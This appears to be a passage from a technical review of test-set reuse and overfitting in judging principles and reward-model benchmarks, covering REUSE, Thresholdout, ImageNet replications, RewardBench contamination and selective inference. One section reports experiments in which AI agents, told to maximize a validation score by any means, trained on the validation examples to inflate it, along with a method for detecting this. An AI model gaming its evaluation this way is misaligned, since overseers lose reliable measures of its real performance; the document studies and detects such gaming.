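The Ladder's protection depends on having a single ranking. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks with several criteria that users can weight themselves. Their hypothetical leaderboard reveals only the best score so far under the requested weighting. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of examples needed for k submissions still grows as log k. But the number of examples rises exponentially with the number of criteria, and reaches √k when there are only a constant multiple of log k criteria.

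The reason is that many more submissions can set a record. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). With equal weights, the second model beats the first. If a user cares only about the second task, the third model beats both. Each submission is therefore the best at something when it arrives, and its score reveals new information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that with enough criteria, an attacker can make this happen at every step. The √k dependence remains even if the leaderboard hides the scores and only names an approximate winner.

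They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each submission was a random rule that sent some prompts to one model and the rest to another. A final submission combined the promising rules by majority vote. They made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other three.

| Average over four benchmarks | New records in the overall score | Task scores of every model not beaten on all tasks |
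|---|---|---|
| Error in the published best score (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attacks that produced a false winner | 48.5% | 95.2% |

A false winner is a final submission that ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. No final submission ranked first on the held-out questions. Even the stricter feedback in the first column, which resembles the Ladder without a margin, produced false winners in nearly half of the trials. The rate ranged from 0.8% on HELM Lite to 76% on LiveBench. Requiring an improvement of at least half a point reduced false winners on HELM Capabilities to 8.4% with overall scores, but only to 66.8% with task scores.

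This matters for judging principles because developers usually see agreement broken down by category, data source or principle, and can use each breakdown as a separate ranking. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Making tens of thousands of random submissions is very different from improving a constitution, and studies of heavily reused benchmarks have mostly found milder effects than the theory allows.

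### REUSE and the history of decisions

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also from September 2026, takes a stricter approach. It considers AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that score better on a fixed test set. Under its method, REUSE, the only feedback the system receives is which change was accepted, if any. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the whole run is then a real improvement.

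The guarantee works by counting the possible histories. Suppose each round offers K candidates, and p changes have been accepted before round t. Those acceptances could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, with K possible winners each time, which makes C(t − 1, p) × K^p histories. For any one history, the next candidates do not depend on the test data, so an ordinary statistical test is valid. REUSE divides the permitted error α among all the tests that could arise, and gives each comparison

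δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

For pass/fail data, REUSE uses an exact version of McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which the candidate and the current system differ. If the two differ on a share d of all items, the smallest improvement that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

Suppose a team tests one revision of a constitution per round at α = 5%, and the old and new versions disagree on 20% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the first revision must be about 4.5 points better to pass reliably. By round 20, after three accepted revisions, a new revision must be 8.9 points better. With 5,000 pairs, these thresholds fall to 2.0 and 4.0 points. Many real improvements would be too small to pass.

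Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop in which a language model adjusted a program for classifying forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and there were 30 runs for each method and test-set size. With 2,000 test examples, the results were:

| Rule for accepting changes | True improvement | Accepted changes per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Overstatement of the final gain |
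|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 points |
| Error divided equally among all planned tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 points |

REUSE beat the equal division even though it has to cover many more possible comparisons. It probably did better because it accepts weaker evidence in the early rounds, when large improvements were still available. With 10,000 examples, the equal division almost caught up, at 6.90 points against 7.19 for REUSE.

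The first row weakens the case for such strict control in this setting. Accepting whatever scored best led to the same true improvement as REUSE and overstated the final gain by less than half a point after 200 rounds on the same 2,000 examples. Nearly one in five accepted changes was useless or harmful, but the damage was small. REUSE is more valuable when each accepted change has a downside, or when someone has to certify that every change was an improvement.

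### What the guarantees are worth with 1,000 to 5,000 pairs

Teams that build constitutions usually have hundreds or a few thousand labelled pairs. The theorem for Thresholdout requires about

n = 1536 × B × ln(4k/β) / τ²

holdout pairs to answer k queries to within τ with probability 1 − β. For 50 queries, a budget of one and 95% confidence, an error of 10 points takes 1.3 million pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the guaranteed error is 160 points, which is meaningless for a number between 0% and 100%. The guarantee is empty at this size even for a single query.

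Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) derived a tighter bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, but it is still not tight enough. The table compares the margins for 50 tests at 95% confidence. Its Thresholdout figures use the tighter bound with the most favourable settings, a threshold of zero and a budget of one.

| Method | Margin with 1,000 pairs | Margin with 5,000 pairs |
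|---|---|---|
| 50 tests fixed in advance | 6.2 points | 2.8 points |
| A new split for each test | 44 points | 19 points |
| Thresholdout | about 100 points | about 44 points |
| One-bit Ladder with up to seven improvements | 5.3 to 10.5 points | 2.4 to 4.7 points |

With 5,000 pairs, Thresholdout's guaranteed limit on error is barely better than the 50 points guaranteed by always answering "50%". It did much better in simulations by Rogers and colleagues, answering all 40,000 queries they tried with errors below 10 points whenever it had more than 5,000 examples. A team could reasonably use it as a precaution, but could not quote a confidence interval from the theorem.

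Rogers and colleagues propose Guess and Check, a way to certify such answers. Any method, including Thresholdout, supplies an estimate and a margin, and the procedure releases the estimate if it is close enough to the result on a separate holdout set. Failed checks use up part of the permitted error, while successful ones use up little. With 2,500 pairs in the holdout set and no earlier failures, the holdout result for the twentieth query has a margin of 4.6 points. A guess with a claimed margin of 8 points would then pass if it lay within 3.4 points of that result. In their simulations, the method performed better than using new splits of the data when there were about 2,000 examples or more.

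The one-bit Ladder has the most useful guarantee in the table because it reveals the least. It suits a team that wants to know whether each revision beats the current constitution, but not one that wants to know each principle's agreement with the labels. The team must also set a maximum number of improvements at the start and stop when it reaches that number.

### When the people or models writing principles can read the pairs

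All of these mechanisms assume that the held-out pairs stay hidden and that developers learn about them only through the permitted answers. Pipelines such as Inverse Constitutional AI and AutoRubric-T2I break this assumption because they show the labelled pairs to the model that writes the principles. A model that reads a pair and its label gets far more than one bit of information, and adding noise to later scores cannot remove it. These pipelines can still use a reusable holdout, but only on pairs that no principle writer has seen, even as examples of errors.

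When Bertran and colleagues showed agents only validation scores, validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. They then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also made the validation sets smaller or added label noise, to reward memorization. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result, in relative terms, at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

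Once a writer of principles has read the pairs, the only protection left against overfitting is that principles are short. For thirty principles of 20 nats each and 5,000 pairs, the PAC-Bayes bound for text written after seeing the labels gives a margin of about 25 points. This is down from 78 points for 500 pairs, but still too wide to be useful.

Bertran and colleagues also used short descriptions to detect overfitting. They summarized each agent's strategy in at most 128 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. If the new agent could not come close to the original validation score, they flagged the checkpoint as overfitted. The method caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

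If a language model's training text included a public preference data set, the model could also propose principles that fit the held-out labels without ever querying them. Bertran and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments but could not rule it out, and they recommend testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

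## How much reused test sets mislead, from ImageNet to reward-model benchmarks

When researchers collected new test images for the best-known image benchmarks, the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones. In theory, enough reuse should make a benchmark's scores misleading. A majority vote among 400 random rules can add 14 points or more to measured agreement on 1,000 pairs, and researchers have tested far more than 400 models on these image benchmarks. The stable rankings are good evidence against applying the worst case to ordinary research, although some of the reasons for that stability do not hold for preference labels. Reward-model benchmarks also have problems largely unrelated to reuse, such as overlap with training data and the way their items are chosen.

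### New test images for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report results on the same 50,000 images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and two colleagues repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could to gather about 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. When they ran published models on the new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

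The order of the models barely changed, even though falls that large look like overfitting. A model that was one point better on the old ImageNet images was about 1.1 points better on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 a one-point advantage grew to about 1.7 points. The newest models also lost the least. If researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old images, those models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, add that models designed before the ImageNet test set existed lost about as much as later ones.

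The better explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often human annotators had confirmed an image's label. Compared with the old images, average accuracy was about 12 points lower on the version meant to match the original set and about 2 points higher on the version with the images that annotators confirmed most often. Changing the rule for choosing images therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points without any overfitting.

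Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. Participants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and the organizers use a second, hidden part once to decide the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that these results deeply surprised them. But Kaggle participants have an unusual reason to avoid chasing the visible score, since they know that the hidden data will decide who wins.

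### Why reuse did so little harm

Image models make many of the same mistakes, so luck inflates the best score on a shared test set less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected from independent mistakes. If K equally good models have errors with correlation ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the inflation by more than a third.

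The size of ImageNet's test set helps even more. Mania and colleagues calculate that its 50,000 images are enough to test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold.

Having many classes also makes a test set harder to exploit. If a guess about a two-way label is wrong, the other answer must be right, but a wrong guess among 1,000 classes leaves 999 possibilities. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of tests needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet used a good model's predictions to narrow the choice for each image, and still gained only about 3 points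 from 5,000 tests. With two-way labels and the same number of items and tests, the majority-vote attack would gain 10 points over chance.

Researchers also tend to check only whether a new model beats the best one so far. Blum and Hardt argued that this check, like their Ladder algorithm, reveals little about the test set.

Arora and Zhang give an upper bound on a particular model's true error, allowing for overfitting to the test set. They imagine an expert who knows nothing discovered since the test set was created. The fewer bits this expert needs to reproduce the model, the less information about the test set the model can contain. For the image model ResNet-152, they needed 426 bits, assuming that the expert already knew the methods of an earlier model, AlexNet. ResNet-152 gets 4.5% of the ImageNet test images wrong when allowed five guesses per image, and the bound puts its true error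 at no more than 7.4%.

The same calculation is much less reassuring for a small benchmark. On a benchmark the size of RewardBench 2 (1,865 items), a model with a 426-bit description and a measured error of 24% could have a true error as high as 53%. The calculation also assumes that the expert knows nothing discovered since the test set appeared. That assumption fails for judging principles if the language model that writes them saw the benchmark in training.

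### Tuning on the test set on purpose

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) deliberately breaks the usual rule against tuning hyperparameters on test data, to see how much harm this does. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. The experiments covered CIFAR-10, a small artificial data set (MNIST-1D), and three language tasks from the GLUE benchmark: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

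For each task, they ran 30 trials on each of eight model designs. In each trial, they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained the model with 30 random combinations of settings, for a total of 36,000 trained models across all tasks. They then chose the best combination once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the two choices on the test set.

Choosing models on the test set produced significantly higher scores on all five tasks than choosing them on validation data. But the gain was mild compared with the variation from other sources, such as how the data was split, and the two methods often chose the same model. When every design was tuned on the test set, the ranking of the designs hardly changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can fairly compare models that were all tuned this way. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one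 tuned on validation data is unfair, because only the first has the advantage.

Researchers often tune and report on the same GLUE development data because the official test labels are secret. For example, the developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times on the smaller GLUE tasks and kept the run that did best on the development set.

The 30 combinations in this study were random, so none was chosen in response to an earlier score. The results therefore show the harm from picking the best of 30, which is milder than the harm that repeated revision based on scores can cause.

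### What carries over to preference labels

Preference labels lack the protection that a large number of classes gives a reused test set, because each pair has only two possible winners. The GLUE tasks in the study by Fregonara and colleagues also have two possible answers, and tuning on the test set gave a clear advantage after only three combinations. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and more data, it took around 15.

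Similarity between candidates probably protects reward models more than it protects principles. Many reward models share a base model or training data, so they are likely to make similar mistakes, but candidate principles are often meant to differ. The two principles in the wine stain example, one favouring concision and the other detailed steps, will pick opposite winners for many pairs, so if a small test set understates one principle's agreement with the labels, it probably overstates the other's.

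Small subsets are the greatest weakness. At the same accuracy, a score on 160 items has 18 times the sampling error of a score on 50,000. Most developers read benchmark results category by category, so they are looking at subsets of about 160 items.

An automated search that keeps only improvements is as protected against overfitting the test set as a researcher who does the same. So far, the size of the overstatement has depended mostly on how much data the search uses. Hu and Tang found large overstatements with 16 selection questions, while Sun and colleagues found only a small one with 2,000 test examples. But a program can run tens of thousands of tests in a short time and use every breakdown of the scores. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies provide little evidence about that kind of use, because most of their models predate it.

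### RewardBench and the Skywork case

RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and a reward model passes an item if it gives the chosen response the higher score.

| Category | Pairs | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good and a clearly weaker answer to an ordinary request |
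| Chat Hard | 456 | A good answer and a polished one that misses the point of the request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful or harmless request |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty code or mathematics |

The overall score is the average of the four category scores, so a Chat pair counts about four times as much as a Reasoning pair. For a model that scores about 94%, the standard error of the overall score is roughly half a point.

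Most of RewardBench's prompts came from existing public data sets, which makes overlap with training data likely. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known case in *Skywork-Reward*. Their company, Skywork AI, selected about 80,000 preference pairs from a public collection of 378,000 and trained two reward models on them. The larger, with 27 billion parameters, reached first place on RewardBench.

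The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra, one part of the training data, seemed to overlap with the benchmark. A script had found the overlap by looking for shared runs of at least seven words. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B had generated the Magpie Ultra prompts, and the RewardBench team suspected that its training data had included the benchmark prompts, so the overlap could have occurred without anyone at Skywork copying them.

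Liu and colleagues removed the affected Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original data | 92.5% | 95.8% | 87.3% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, overlap removed | 93.1% | 94.7% | 88.4% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| 27 billion parameters, original data | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
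| 27 billion parameters, overlap removed | 94.3% | 96.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

Both overall scores rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the models had benefited from the shared prompts. The script compared only prompts. The training pairs had their own responses, labelled by another reward model, so training on a shared prompt probably did not help the models tell which of the two benchmark responses was right. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, but they did not test this. The rise of about half a point is also close to the sampling error.

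Even with those pairs removed, the script still matched 460 benchmark prompts to the new training set, down from 673. When Liu and colleagues deleted every pair with a matching prompt, the results stayed virtually the same. Other popular training sets also overlapped with the benchmark. Preference 700K, a collection of about 700,000 pairs, matched 800 benchmark prompts.

A less noticed part of the paper seems to give more reason to doubt RewardBench scores. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimize, by their RewardBench scores. The best scored 93.8% and the next best 93.7%, a difference of about three pairs in 3,000. Filtering the training data further then raised the larger model's score to 96.3%, and adding 20,000 previously discarded pairs raised it to 96.8%. They withheld these models, partly because they could not tell whether the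 higher scores reflected a better reward model or overfitting. They could not settle this with RewardBench alone, because they had already used it to judge the changes.

### Overlap in rival training sets

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a reward model of the same name that can search for evidence before it judges. It beat its rivals on RewardBench by less than they had expected. They attributed this to the training data of two rivals, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, which overlapped substantially with the benchmark, while their own data overlapped very little.

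The scores support this explanation for JudgeLRM but not for RM-R1. OpenReward beat JudgeLRM by 7.1 points on PandaLM, another set of human preferences, but by only 3.2 on RewardBench, as one would expect if overlap had helped JudgeLRM. OpenReward's lead over RM-R1, however, was larger on RewardBench (9.3 points) than on PandaLM (6.7).

Differences in test procedure may matter more than either effect. Hu and colleagues report a RewardBench score of 68.3% for RM-R1, while *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.8% for what appears to be the same model on most of the same pairs.

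An overlap count also can't show what a model learned. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the shared items, as Skywork did, and to make this comparison separately for shared prompts and for shared pairs of responses with their labels.

### RewardBench 2 and the 20-point fall

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from prompts that nobody had published. About 70% came from real conversations with chatbots, which users had agreed to share, and a check against twenty common language-model benchmarks found no overlap. An initial set of around 3,000 prompts shrank to 1,865 after further checks. Each prompt outside the Ties domain has one right response and three wrong ones, and the method for telling them apart depends on the domain:

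| Domain | Prompts | How the right response was identified |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among answers, followed by a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics, and people checked every item |
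| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Handmade questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

New prompts also make it easier to trust that benchmark scores relate to performance in practical use. If a reward-model benchmark borrows prompts from a mathematics test, a correlation between scores on the two may only reflect the shared prompts.

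Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but not all of that drop is evidence of overfitting. The new format alone would lower scores, because a model must rank the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. Skywork's original 27-billion-parameter model picked the right response in 93.8% of RewardBench pairs. If it had the same chance of beating each of three wrong responses, independently, it would beat all three only 83% of the time. It scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, so up to 11 of the 18 points it lost could come from the extra wrong responses. Mistakes on the same prompt tend to occur together, which makes the format's effect smaller. The new benchmark also has harder subjects, such as precise instruction following, which RewardBench did not test and on which the same model scored only 40.3%.

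The two Skywork versions provide another check on the effect of the overlap. With the shared prompts removed from its training data, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2, half a percentage point less than the original, so the two versions were about equally good on new prompts.

Malik and colleagues trained many reward models without tuning them for either benchmark, and scores on the two benchmarks correlated more strongly for these models than for outside developers' models. They see this as a possible sign that outside developers had optimized for the first benchmark, RewardBench. The evidence is weak, because the outside models also differ more from each other in design and training data. To measure overfitting directly, someone would have to repeat the original construction procedure with new prompts, as Recht and colleagues did with new images for ImageNet, and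 see whether the scores of the most heavily tuned models drop the most.

Among RewardBench 2's domains, Factuality scores correlated most strongly with best-of-N sampling results. Math scores predicted results in mathematics and coding well, while Focus and Ties scores predicted little. For RLHF training, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model rather than use the finished reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they also recommend using the benchmark as a target for improvement, which encourages developers to test on it repeatedly. However, the benchmark's high correlation with best-of-N results comes from models with a wide range of scores. It provides less evidence about whether a one-point gain near the top, reached after many attempts, would be useful.

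The prompts will not stay unseen either. Sculley and colleagues consider leakage a greater danger than overfitting for today's language models. Every major model they tested could describe the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They propose treating test data as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that rule, a public benchmark has leaked when it is released. As Kaggle staff, they have an interest in promoting competitions with new tasks, but their rule is a sensible precaution for any benchmark that developers can download.

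### Items chosen because two judges agree

Benchmark builders often select items by agreement, much as other developers select principles. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, and an automatic scorer graded the answers from 0 to 100. The builders paired answers with clearly different grades, then asked a law student to compare each pair. They kept a pair only if the student preferred the answer with the higher grade.

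The automatic scorer was a fixed formula for 182 of the pairs and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the other 1,149. The filter removes many wrong labels, but it also favours judges that resemble the scorer. Suppose the scorer is right on 80% of pairs and the student on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 74% of pairs, and 97% of the labels on those pairs are correct. A judge that always decides like the scorer would get 100% on those pairs, while an equally accurate judge whose mistakes are independent of theirs would get 78%.

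The advantage is probably smaller in the actual benchmark. The scorer saw the rubrics and a reference answer, which the tested judges did not see in the main comparison, so even the same model would often decide differently. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9%, ahead of every Gemini model tested.

The filter also has an effect that resembles the winner's curse, because it kept only pairs on which the student and the scorer had agreed. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison blind on about 67 pairs (5%), a person agreed with the automatic preference only 80% of the time, or 86% excluding ties. Two people agreed with each other about as often. Claude's score is therefore at least as high as the rate at which a second person confirms the labels. Above that rate, a higher score may reflect similarity to the scorer as much as better legal judgment.

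Reward models' rankings on LegalRewardBench closely matched their rankings when used to select answers. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models choose the best of four answers to questions from two other legal benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the results and the LegalRewardBench scores. But they used only 50 questions from each benchmark, and one of them, LawBench, had also supplied the questions for 182 of the pairs in LegalRewardBench.

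RewardBench 2 uses a similar filter for Factuality, where two language models had to agree about a response. In the ImageNet experiment, a comparable filter that chose the images on which annotators agreed most raised scores a great deal but hardly changed the order of the models. The order is less reliable when a language model does the filtering, because some of the judges being ranked may be closely related to that model.

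### Guidance learned from part of a benchmark

Yue and colleagues used a benchmark both to write guidance for judges and to test it. Their method, Eval-Skill, has a language model use 100 labelled items from each domain to write a procedure and a list of principles for judging that domain. The method proposes five procedures, keeps the two that do best on the 100 items, adds a merged version, and then adds principles. It then picks the best of eight candidates on the same 100 items. The remaining items serve as test data.

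With this guidance, agreement on the unused items of five RewardBench 2 domains rose from 57.0% to 70.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 68.3% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are fair estimates for new items from the same benchmark, although some domain scores are imprecise. Precise instruction following has only 160 items, which left 60 for testing, so a score near 43% has a standard error of 6 points.

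The results also aren't comparable with ordinary leaderboard scores, because Yue and colleagues left out the Ties domain and DeepSeek had guidance based on 100 labelled examples from each of the other domains. DeepSeek's 86.8% therefore doesn't show that it judges better than the best reward model Malik and colleagues list, which scored 84.1%. The labelled examples can reveal how the benchmark's builders think. In Safety, for instance, the right answer depends on a particular policy about which requests a model should refuse, and Qwen3-8B's agreement there rose from 69.6% to 93.3%.

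The guidance often failed when Yue and colleagues applied it outside the domain it was written for. Instructions written for Factuality raised Qwen3-8B's agreement on that domain by 23% in relative terms but lowered it by 8% on Focus. Instructions written for Focus lowered agreement on Factuality by 21%. Similarly, in the original RewardBench, guidance from Chat Hard helped on other Chat Hard pairs but lowered agreement on Chat by 13%. The guidance therefore partly reflected how one kind of item had been made. Mathematics and reasoning guidance transferred much better, with gains of 10% or more in nearly every combination.

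More selection brought little improvement. When Yue and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the guidance, test accuracy soon stopped rising and fluctuated, which they attribute partly to overfitting on the 100 items. In another experiment, increasing the number of versions compared in the last stage from 1 to 32 raised accuracy from 69.95% to 70.18%. With 100 items per domain, the measurements were probably too noisy to identify the best of 32 similar versions.

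### Hidden variants on leaderboards

A leaderboard usually shows one score per model without showing how many versions the developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

The possible gain shrinks as each variant gets more votes. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and win half of their comparisons. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error of a win rate is 0.9 percentage points, and the highest of the 27 measured win rates should be about two standard errors too high. That is 1.8 percentage points, or about 13 points on the Arena's rating scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. With 500 votes each, the expected gain is about 31 rating points.

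On the Arena, similarity between models does not protect against this, because each variant faces different visitors and questions. Variants tested on ImageNet all face the same images and so share their luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. New votes after a release should gradually remove the luck, as long as the published rating depends mainly on them. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference.

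Reward-model benchmarks allow the same practice, since anyone can download the items and test a hundred versions privately. For a model that scores about 75% on RewardBench 2, the overall score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The score averages six domains with equal weight, so nearly 90% of the sampling variance comes from the three smallest, which together contain only 445 of the 1,865 prompts. The best of ten equally good variants would score about 1.8 points too high if their errors were independent, and 1.1 points too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, as with the ImageNet models. Among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, an extra 1.8 points would move the fifteenth-place model up to eighth.

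Selection of this kind is easier to interpret when developers report it. Malik and colleagues state that their table of newly trained models shows the best result across settings and random seeds for each combination of base model and data, so readers can expect those scores to be a little high.

The most reassuring result of Fregonara and colleagues is that model rankings held up in their experiments, where every model had the same number of attempts on the same test set. Hidden selection also undermines this result, because on a public leaderboard one team may have tried a single model and another team fifty. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues of leaderboards for models that predict how drugs behave in the body, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test data climbed into the top ranks.

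## Confidence intervals and tests that account for selection

A 95% confidence interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, provided the researchers chose what to measure before seeing the data. Developers break this condition when they calculate the interval for whichever principle scored best. Suppose 100 principles are equally good and their errors are independent. The interval around the best score misses that principle's true agreement rate whenever any of the 100 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. It therefore contains the true rate with probability 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. For the best of ten principles, the probability is about 78%.

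Selective inference provides tests and intervals that stay valid for quantities chosen by looking at the data. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review the main methods and use simulations to show when they matter. When no candidate was better than the others, an ordinary 90% interval for the winner contained the true value in fewer than 1% of simulated data sets. The figure was 78% with moderate differences between candidates and 89% with large differences, where luck has little effect on which candidate wins. Pools of judging principles often contain many candidates of similar quality, and ordinary intervals are least reliable in that situation.

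### Splitting the labels

The simplest remedy is to select principles on one part of the labelled pairs and calculate the confidence interval on the rest. The two parts must be independent, so pairs that share a prompt should stay together. Developers can use the first part in any way, including reading it, changing their minds and keeping no record of what they tried, and the ordinary formula still works on the second part.

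Splitting the preference pairs leaves fewer for choosing a principle and fewer for measuring its agreement, as *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) points out. If a team divides 1,000 pairs in half, a measured agreement of 70% has a margin of error of 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 points if the team had fixed the principle in advance and used all 1,000 pairs. The team is also more likely to choose a mediocre principle, because it compares the candidates on only 500 pairs.

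A principle that rarely applies may have no relevant pairs in the second part of the data, which makes its interval infinitely wide. This happened to some groups in a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, who used a decision tree to divide the data into groups and then estimated each group's average. In one of Clifford and colleagues' AlpacaEval runs, some very narrow principles applied to no test pairs.

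Data thinning is a related method that splits each measurement instead of the data set. It uses random noise to turn one number into two independent ones, which helps when there is only one measurement per candidate. It offers nothing new for preference labels, because a single match or miss can't be divided into two independent, informative parts, and thinning the total number of matches amounts to splitting the pairs at random.

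### Simultaneous intervals

Developers can also use all the pairs both to select a principle and to estimate its agreement with the labels, if they widen the intervals enough that all of them, including the selected principle's, are likely to contain the true agreement rates. The Bonferroni correction does this with the union bound described earlier. For 100 principles, each interval extends 3.48 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. With 500 pairs and agreement near 50%, it extends 7.8 percentage points instead of 4.4.

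Berk, Brown and colleagues developed this idea for regression in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (2013). Their intervals allow for every coefficient in every model an analyst might have chosen when deciding which variables to include. The guarantee is strong, but the calculation must cover every possible subset of variables, which becomes computationally demanding, as *Selective Inference via Marginal Screening for High Dimensional Classification* (2019) notes. The method also requires a pool of candidates that someone could list in advance.

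Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, criticize such intervals for being symmetric around the winner's score. That score is too high on average, so the intervals must be wider to cover the true score, and much of their upper half adds little coverage.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) show in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* how much accounting for selection can widen a confidence interval. They estimated how much better a set of eight language models would do than its best member if every question went to a model that could answer it. On 300 questions from the test MMLU, the gap was 30.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval ran from 25.5 to 36.2 points, but it did not account for their having picked the best model on the same questions. The simultaneous interval, which did, ran from 18.1 to 42.6. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the gap was 9.7 points, and the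 interval grew from 6.6–13.6 to 1.6–18.1. They also prove that if the best model is chosen on separate data, an ordinary exact interval is valid for the gap to the chosen model.

A subtler weakness of simultaneous intervals is that they can make teams most overconfident when they have picked the wrong candidate. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrate this with simulations in which one candidate is four standard errors better than all the others. The 90% Bonferroni interval contained the winner's true value in 98% of all simulated data sets, but in only 81% of those where an inferior candidate won by luck. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer a guarantee that holds for each possible choice separately, although they accept that statisticians disagree about this.

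### Conditioning on having been kept

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, propose controlling a test's error rate given that someone decided to run it. A test of a principle that passed a filter then compares it with other principles that passed.

Take the earlier filter, which keeps a principle if it is right on at least 13 of 20 pairs. A principle scores 14. If it were no better than a coin flip, it would score 14 or more with probability 0.058, which is the ordinary one-sided p-value. But nobody would be testing it if it had scored below 13. The conditional p-value allows for this:

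P(X ≥ 14 | X ≥ 13) = P(X ≥ 14) / P(X ≥ 13) = 0.058 / 0.132 = 0.44

So 44% of the coin flips that pass the filter score at least 14, and the result is no evidence that the principle works. Higher scores hold up better:

| Pairs right out of 20 | Ordinary p-value | p-value given at least 13 right |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.132 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.058 | 0.44 |
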